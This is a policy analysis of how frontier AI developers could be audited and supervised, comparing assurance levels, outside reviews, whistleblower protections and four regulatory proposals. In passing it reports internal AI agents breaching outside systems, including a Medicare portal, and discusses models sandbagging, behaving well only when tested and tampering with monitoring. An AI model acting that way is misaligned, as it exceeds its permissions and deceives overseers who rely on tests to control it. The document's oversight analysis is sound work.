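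The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
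| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings, full safety documents, incident records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, training data, computing records and any decision or employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
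| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on the company's own account of what happens beyond the system under test. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditor, and AAL-4 could also help two countries verify a treaty. Neither was feasible in January 2026. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies.

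A tester with no internal access can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but has great difficulty showing that it isn't. A request may fail only because a filter blocks it, and someone who steals the model could remove the filter. The model may also perform badly on purpose (sandbagging). The tester also can't find out whether the company followed its own rules before release or has a more dangerous model that it hasn't announced.

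This limitation would have mattered in 2026. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and the Claude models that broke into outside systems were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. So somebody testing only the companies' public products would have learned nothing about these incidents. An AAL-2 auditor, who sees records of past incidents and interviews staff, would have had a reasonable chance of learning about any that the company had already found. The auditor would have had to search the records independently to find the others.

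Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their organisations could gain from a rule requiring more of it. Their list of what each level can miss is especially useful because they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own assessments.

### Outside reviews in 2025 and 2026

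In December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer could. Few had early or deeper access. They usually tested what models could do and seldom examined how companies made decisions. Some developers didn't name the evaluators they had used. *Frontier AI Auditing* also found that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

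METR did one of the first reviews that reached AAL-1. In 2025 it examined Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work or its oversight. METR had non-public information about the company's reasoning and could publish its disagreements. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. This removes the usual conflict of interest over fees, but METR still depends on the companies for access. A review of one risk report also can't establish how carefully the company behaves elsewhere.

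OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, each at its own expense. A rival has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them, so this could be an alternative to hiring an auditor. But the companies tested models that were already public, and neither could inspect how the other had trained them. Two competitors might also agree to overlook each other's faults, although there is no evidence that these two did. In another review that year, outsiders examined OpenAI's safety work before it released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. Reviewing that work before release was useful because a company can't recall a model once people have copied it.

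Taxpayers fund AISI, so its income doesn't depend on pleasing a developer. The Mythos 5 test shows the value of this independence, since the institute published an account that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. It then investigated the causes and released its findings on the same day as Anthropic's assessment. Some of its work with companies has involved deeper access, including to internal documents and the written reasoning a model produces before answering. But it tests models by agreement, and a company could refuse.

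The reviews produced useful findings, but most examined a single model at one point in time. None gave an outsider a continuing view of a company's internal agents, where the 2026 incidents happened. Anthropic's evaluation partner also seems to have overlooked the internet connection in its own tests from at least January until Anthropic's search in July. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently, which would let an outsider question the company's explanation as well as its model.

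### How many qualified auditors there are

There is no reliable count of the people who could audit a frontier AI developer, so for now their number can only be roughly estimated. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended that companies, investors and philanthropists fund research into how much audit capacity exists.

Perhaps a dozen organisations have tested frontier models with more access than an ordinary customer gets. They include METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes. If each has 10 to 30 people who can do the technical work, there are between 120 and 360 such people. Far fewer could lead an audit of a whole company, which also requires experience of security, corporate records and interviewing. A few dozen such people seems plausible, given how few reviews had reached even AAL-1 by the end of 2025. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor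 of two.

This may be enough for each of the six companies in the White House accord to have a moderate audit every year. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, a $1 million audit pays for two specialists for a year, so six audits need 12 full-time specialists. Even if proper audits cost four times as much, they would need only 48.

In practice, the shortage is worse than these figures show. The same experts already test new models before release, and developers can offer them much higher salaries. Many also own shares in an AI company or have recently worked for one. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other people with a conflict of interest do narrower technical work if they disclose the conflict. It also suggests training academics, who often have the skills and may have fewer ties to the industry.

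### Warnings from employees

Employees know more about a developer than any outside auditor, but the best-known warnings have come from people who had already left. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril.

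Such statements show that some well-informed people were worried, but they are weak evidence of any particular danger because they contained few details an outsider could check. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the vagueness. Leaving ends a person's access to the company's records, so a regulator learns more from an employee who reports a problem and stays.

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which covered even vague criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign with about $1.7 million in shares at stake, according to The New York Times. OpenAI apologised after the Vox report and released former employees from the terms. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement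 clauses and said it would not enforce them.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many AI risks were not yet illegal. The newer state laws partly address this problem.

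Employees have also organised, though mostly over the military use of AI. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. None of these campaigns gave employees the right to inspect safety records or to stop a dangerous test in the way that miners' representatives in Queensland can stop dangerous work.

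Staff at AI companies could probably win such powers if enough of them wanted to, because they are hard to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees proved more powerful than the board that was supposed to oversee the company. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it, but more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of the employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal had put in doubt.

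## Designing an arrangement for frontier AI developers

AI developers caught some serious problems in 2026, but often months late, and outsiders rarely had enough access to check their work. How far a regulator can rely on developers' monitoring depends on five conditions: measurable standards, monitors who belong to a profession with its own licence and code, protected workers, auditors who don't depend on one client, and a regulator able to repeat the tests. Frontier AI doesn't yet fully meet any of them, but some would be much easier to meet than others.

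### What examiners can measure

Examiners can already measure some dangers. Britain's AISI, for example, has tested models with a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Examiners can count how many steps a model completes.

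In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of standard tests meant to help government agencies judge the risk AI models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the first benchmark from Scale's work with the federal testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so officials who used the tests on Meta's models would need to check the questions themselves.

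ARI's blueprint for federal law would require every safety framework to cover five kinds of risk. For each kind, the table gives an example of what examiners can count and a question that counting can't answer.

| Risk | What examiners can count | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Correct answers to dangerous technical questions | Whether a novice could turn the answers into a weapon |
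| Cyberattacks | Steps completed in a simulated attack | Whether real defenders would stop the attack |
| Automated AI research | Share of computing power spent on autonomous work | Whether people still control the research |
| Harmful manipulation | Change in volunteers' opinions after talking to the model | How much influence is too much |
| Loss of control | Forbidden actions per thousand runs | Whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking |

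A count can serve as a standard only if someone sets a limit, and no law specifies how many of the 32 steps a model may complete before its developer has to restrict it. With such limits, the condition would hold fairly well for cyberattacks and chemistry. It would still hold poorly for loss of control, because a low count might only mean that the model behaves well during tests.

Developers also update their models almost weekly, so an annual certificate could be about 50 versions out of date when it expires, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A developer's duties would then continue when it replaced a model, and could extend to models it uses only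 internally. Test results would still go out of date, so a regulator would need to hear about major changes and be able to order a new examination at short notice.

### Licences, shares and jobs

Nobody needs a licence to examine an AI model. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. But no professional body can stop an evaluator who breaks the standard from working, as one could with a pharmacist or an actuary. A regulator could create a substitute for professional discipline fairly quickly by licensing the lead examiner as well as the examiner's firm. An examiner who signed a false report would then lose the right to sign another, even after moving to a different firm.

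Shares in AI companies are a harder problem. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Requiring examiners to sell their shares is reasonable, but it could cost some of the best candidates a fortune and further shrink a small pool of experts. Ball suggests alternatives, such as keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards of certifying bodies and limiting the proportion of staff with that experience. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds public registers of conflicts and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits.

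Protection for the developers' own employees is also incomplete, but legislatures can easily close the gaps in state laws by widening the definition of a protected worker. Making employers replace lost shares is more expensive, but only companies that retaliated would pay.

### Auditors with only a few clients

The regulator cannot control how many developers there are, so auditors for this industry will probably always depend on each client more than a large accounting firm does.

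Having few developers also makes it easier for the regulator to assign the auditors itself, which reduces each developer's influence over its auditor. The regulator could read every report in full and notice if a developer kept objecting to strict auditors.

### Repeating the tests

A second team can test exactly the same AI model if the developer keeps a copy of its files, whereas a factory may have changed by the time an inspector returns. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and describes the institute's evaluations as reproducible. The institute and its American counterpart have also jointly tested the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the institute published their assessment.

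Evaluating a model takes more than rerunning the same questions. The think tank IFP explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full abilities. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to tell whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the question was faulty. Two competent teams can therefore get different results unless they share their methods.

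Another advantage is that a developer can store digital records of everything its agents do, and examiners can search those records with AI. A regulator couldn't watch a recording of every weld in an aircraft. The developer still controls the records, so the law should require it to keep them for a set period and make it a crime to alter them.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the auditors were filing false reports and the second team measured the pollution directly. If an AI model conceals its abilities, an honest second team will get the same reassuring result. Beaumont reports that AISI is experimenting with ways to detect such behaviour, but a regulator can't yet rely on them.

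Comparing tests with ordinary use can help examiners judge whether the tests are misleading. Suppose they find forbidden actions in 1 percent of a random sample of a model's everyday work, but none in 300 tests of similar tasks. If the model behaved the same way in both, the chance of finding none in the tests would be only about 5 percent (0.99^300), so the examiners should suspect that the tests are misleading. This comparison can't reveal a dangerous ability that the model has never used, because it relies on records of past behaviour.

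Examiners also need access. The AI Security Institute describes its access to developers' approaches as privileged, but The New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how developers build and train the leading models. The institute has no regulatory power, so a developer can decide how much to show it. Of the five conditions, the regulator's ability to repeat the tests is technically the easiest to meet, but it needs a law that guarantees access.

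### Four proposals

Four proposals address these problems differently. Ball would license private certifiers. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would give officials broad access and discretion. Bennett, in an essay on the online forum LessWrong, would add continuous monitoring by people who specialise in one company, as bank regulators do. ARI would begin with government examiners and might add private ones later.

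| Question | Ball | Wills | Bennett | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, above a threshold such as computing power | Yes | Yes, if they pass thresholds for computing power and spending |
| Who examines them? | A private certifier that the developer chooses | Officials | A dedicated team of officials for each company | Officials, perhaps joined later by private verifiers |
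| Who judges whether precautions are adequate? | The certifier, under its own standards | Officials, case by case | The dedicated team | The government, under minimum federal standards |
| Does taking part protect a developer from lawsuits? | Yes, over misuse by customers | Not part of the proposal | Not part of the proposal | No |

### Private certifiers with liability protection

In Ball's proposal, a government commission licenses several private bodies, and each publishes its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer can choose one of these bodies and submit to an annual audit. In return, victims can't bring tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury or loss) against the developer for harm its customers cause by misusing its models.

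The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also remains liable for harm from its own use of a model, so the scheme would not have shielded OpenAI from a claim over the Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI. If a single agency chooses badly, the whole industry has to follow its mistake, whereas competing certifiers could try different methods, including automated monitoring, and specialise in different kinds of company. Ball's argument for the liability protection is also reasonable. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company just because a criminal used a phone, and victims receive only about half the money awarded in American tort cases. Without some liability protection, the first detailed safety standards for AI might come from judges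 and juries with no particular expertise.

But developers could look for the most lenient certifier, as builders in England could choose an undemanding inspector. Ball's proposal addresses this by letting the commission revoke a careless certifier's licence, which removes the liability protection from every developer that certifier approved. Careful developers would therefore want to avoid a lax certifier.

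This threat would be more believable in an industry with hundreds of firms. If three of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The commission might hesitate to revoke it, as regulators often do when their only sanction is drastic. Ball intended the sanction for serious misconduct, so the commission would also need milder ones, such as fining a certifier or barring it from taking new clients.

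The proposal also leaves certifiers to judge what is adequate and lets the least careful developers stay out. Ball suggests ending the full protection when a harm passes a threshold, for example $500 million in property damage. Developers would then still have a strong reason to prevent the worst disasters.

### Supervision by officials

Wills would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. At first they might only spread good practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

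This approach suits an industry that changes faster than a legislature can write rules. Officials can start gently, learn how the companies work and become stricter if the evidence becomes more worrying. They can also learn about internal models before the public does.

The same discretion is the main weakness. Wills acknowledges that supervisors might make arbitrary decisions, defer too much to companies that pay far more, or leave developers unsure how to comply. Supervisors' access could also make them a target for hackers, though reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises would reduce that risk. Arbitrary decisions are already a problem, according to ARI, which complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

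In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use this kind of power only if no other approach can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. This is plausible for judging new dangers, but less so for routine checks against a published limit, which don't need much discretion.

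Bennett's version instead addresses the risk that a yearly visit will miss a danger that develops in a few weeks. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank groups. Such a team gets to know one company well enough to notice when an explanation doesn't make sense.

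A similar team at OpenAI might have shortened the 54 days it took the company to document the Medicare breach, by insisting on a weekly search of its agents' records. However, AI safety has few standard measures comparable to the capital and losses that banks report. A supervisor could start with simple figures, such as the number of agents with internet access, the number of blocked actions and the time staff took to investigate each blocked action.

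Bank supervision also shows that close attention isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had noticed many of its problems but hadn't made it fix them in time. A team that works with one company for years may also come to see things as the company does. To counter this, regulators can rotate staff at least every five years and sometimes examine the same issue at every company at once, which makes unusual leniency easier to spot.

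### The ARI blueprint

ARI combines parts of the other approaches. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government sets minimum standards for their safety frameworks and always judges adequacy itself. Compliance checks could move to private verifiers in three phases:

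1. The government carries out every examination.
2. For each kind of risk, the government and one licensed verifier both check the developer's compliance. The developer chooses the verifier.
3. Two licensed verifiers check compliance. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Oversight of each kind of risk moves to the next phase only when the regulator certifies that there are enough qualified verifiers for that risk. The government keeps doing a share of the examinations in every phase, so its staff can reproduce the verifiers' work. The regulator pays the verifiers from a fund that developers pay into. A cap limits how much of a verifier's income can come from any one developer, and verifiers rotate periodically.

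This design's best feature is that it works even if no good private verifiers ever appear. It also includes a back-check, because a marked difference between two examinations of the same developer leads to a review. If each verifier independently had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, the chance of both missing it would be 9 percent. The improvement would be smaller if they used the same tests, since they would tend to miss the same violations.

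The safeguards can conflict in such a small industry. If only two verifiers were qualified to examine cyberattack risks, both would have to examine every developer, and the government would have no choice of verifier. A third would give it a choice. But with five developers, the three verifiers would share ten examinations a year, so each would have only three or four clients and earn 25 to 33 percent of its income for this work from each. Verifiers could not meet a lower cap on the share of revenue from one client unless they covered several kinds of risk or found other work.

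The most serious objection concerns delay. ARI proposes that when there is a dispute over whether a safety measure is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until it is resolved. That is sensible if the regulator can decide within days. A delay like those at England's new building regulator would be intolerable for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks, and the company would soon complain to politicians.

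ARI has a faster procedure for emergencies. An order to stop a dangerous activity takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. To get an extension, the government has to provide substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This procedure is harder to use arbitrarily than a general power to delay releases, but it requires experts who can assemble the evidence in three days.

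ARI and Ball disagree most clearly about lawsuits. ARI would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination, so a victim could still argue in court that the examiners had missed something. This seems the better starting point while the examinations are untested. Ball is right that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something in return for joining, but ARI's scheme doesn't need to because it is compulsory.

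### How many examiners it would take

An example gives a rough idea of the staff that the ARI blueprint would need. It depends on these assumptions, of which only the number of risks and the arrangement of the phases come from ARI:

- The law covers five developers.
- Examiners check each developer's compliance and the adequacy of its framework for all five risks once a year, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 examinations.
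- Each examination takes one person a year.
- In phase three, the government keeps all 25 adequacy examinations and repeats a fifth of the 25 compliance examinations, or one for each kind of risk.

| Work per year | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy examinations by the government | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Compliance examinations by the government | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Compliance examinations by private verifiers | 0 | 25 | 50 |
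| Government examiners | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| All examiners | 50 | 75 | 80 |

Delegation cuts the number of examiners the government needs from 50 to 30, but raises the total number needed from 50 to 80 because two verifiers now do the work that one official did. It is a poor way to deal with a general shortage of experts, then, and makes more sense if private verifiers can hire people whom the government can't, or if a second opinion is worth the extra cost.

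Britain's AISI has enough technical staff for phase one, but they already have other work, including research and advice to the security services. AISI has £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff, so 50 examiners would be up to half of its technical team.

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what AISI gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP put the centre's operating budget at $15 million by including part of a loan. In IFP's cost model, a technical post costs about $350,000 a year, or roughly $450,000 with allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing. At the higher figure, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. Phase one would cost about $23 million, so the centre couldn't pay for it even if it stopped all its other work.

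One person-year per examination is also probably too low. If each AI developer had the 15 to 20 supervisors that the Federal Reserve assigned to each large bank group, the regulator would need 75 to 100 people, or 1.5 to 2 for each of the 50 examinations. It would need more people to write the standards, license verifiers and investigate complaints.

The cost is small by the industry's standards. A hundred examiners would cost about $45 million a year, so five developers splitting this equally would pay $9 million each. That is less than 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

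Hiring the examiners would be harder. IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200 in its model, and AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000. Many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, which shows that some experts will accept much lower pay for public work. AISI's clear mission and access to the leading models probably helped it recruit them.

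The American centre has had less to offer experts. ABC News reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An expert who could earn far more elsewhere has little reason to join if the work might stay secret or the director might leave within months.

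The government could borrow some specialists. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a federal taskforce on testing AI that includes experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and other agencies. It is better to borrow experts on nuclear weapons or disease than to hire them, because they need to stay close to their own laboratories. The core team should be permanent, to avoid the delays that borrowed teams caused at England's building regulator.

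More money wouldn't be enough without legal powers. The centre still relies on voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the law doesn't define the centre's responsibilities, and doubts that funding at British levels would give it the authority it needs. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would be a useful start, but a regulator also needs the power to enter a company, demand records and order changes.

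### A checklist for legislators

A legislature should complete these steps before it lets a regulator rely on developers' staff or private verifiers:

1. Define which companies the law covers, and include the models they use internally.
2. Name a regulator whose leaders politicians can't easily dismiss, and require it to publish its methods and main findings.
3. Give it access to models, records, premises and employees, and require developers to keep exact copies of tested models.
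4. Pay for it through a levy on developers, with salaries high enough to fill at least 50 examiner posts. Start hiring before developers' deadlines take effect.
5. Have it set minimum standards with numerical limits where possible, and state who decides when there is no number.
6. Protect employees, contractors and auditors who report dangers directly to the regulator, and make employers replace lost shares as well as pay.
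7. Create a range of sanctions, from warnings and large fines to an emergency stop that a court reviews within days.
8. Require the regulator to complete at least one full round of examinations itself, so that it knows what a competent one looks like and how long it takes.

The regulator can then begin to delegate:

9. License verifiers and their lead examiners for one kind of risk at a time, starting with those that are easiest to measure, such as cyberattacks. The regulator should assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund.
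10. For at least a year, have officials and verifiers examine the same developers separately, and compare their results before reducing the government's share.
11. Publish in advance what would make the regulator take a task back, and keep enough government examiners to do it.
12. Keep the judgement of adequacy and all penalties with the government, and review the whole arrangement after a fixed period.
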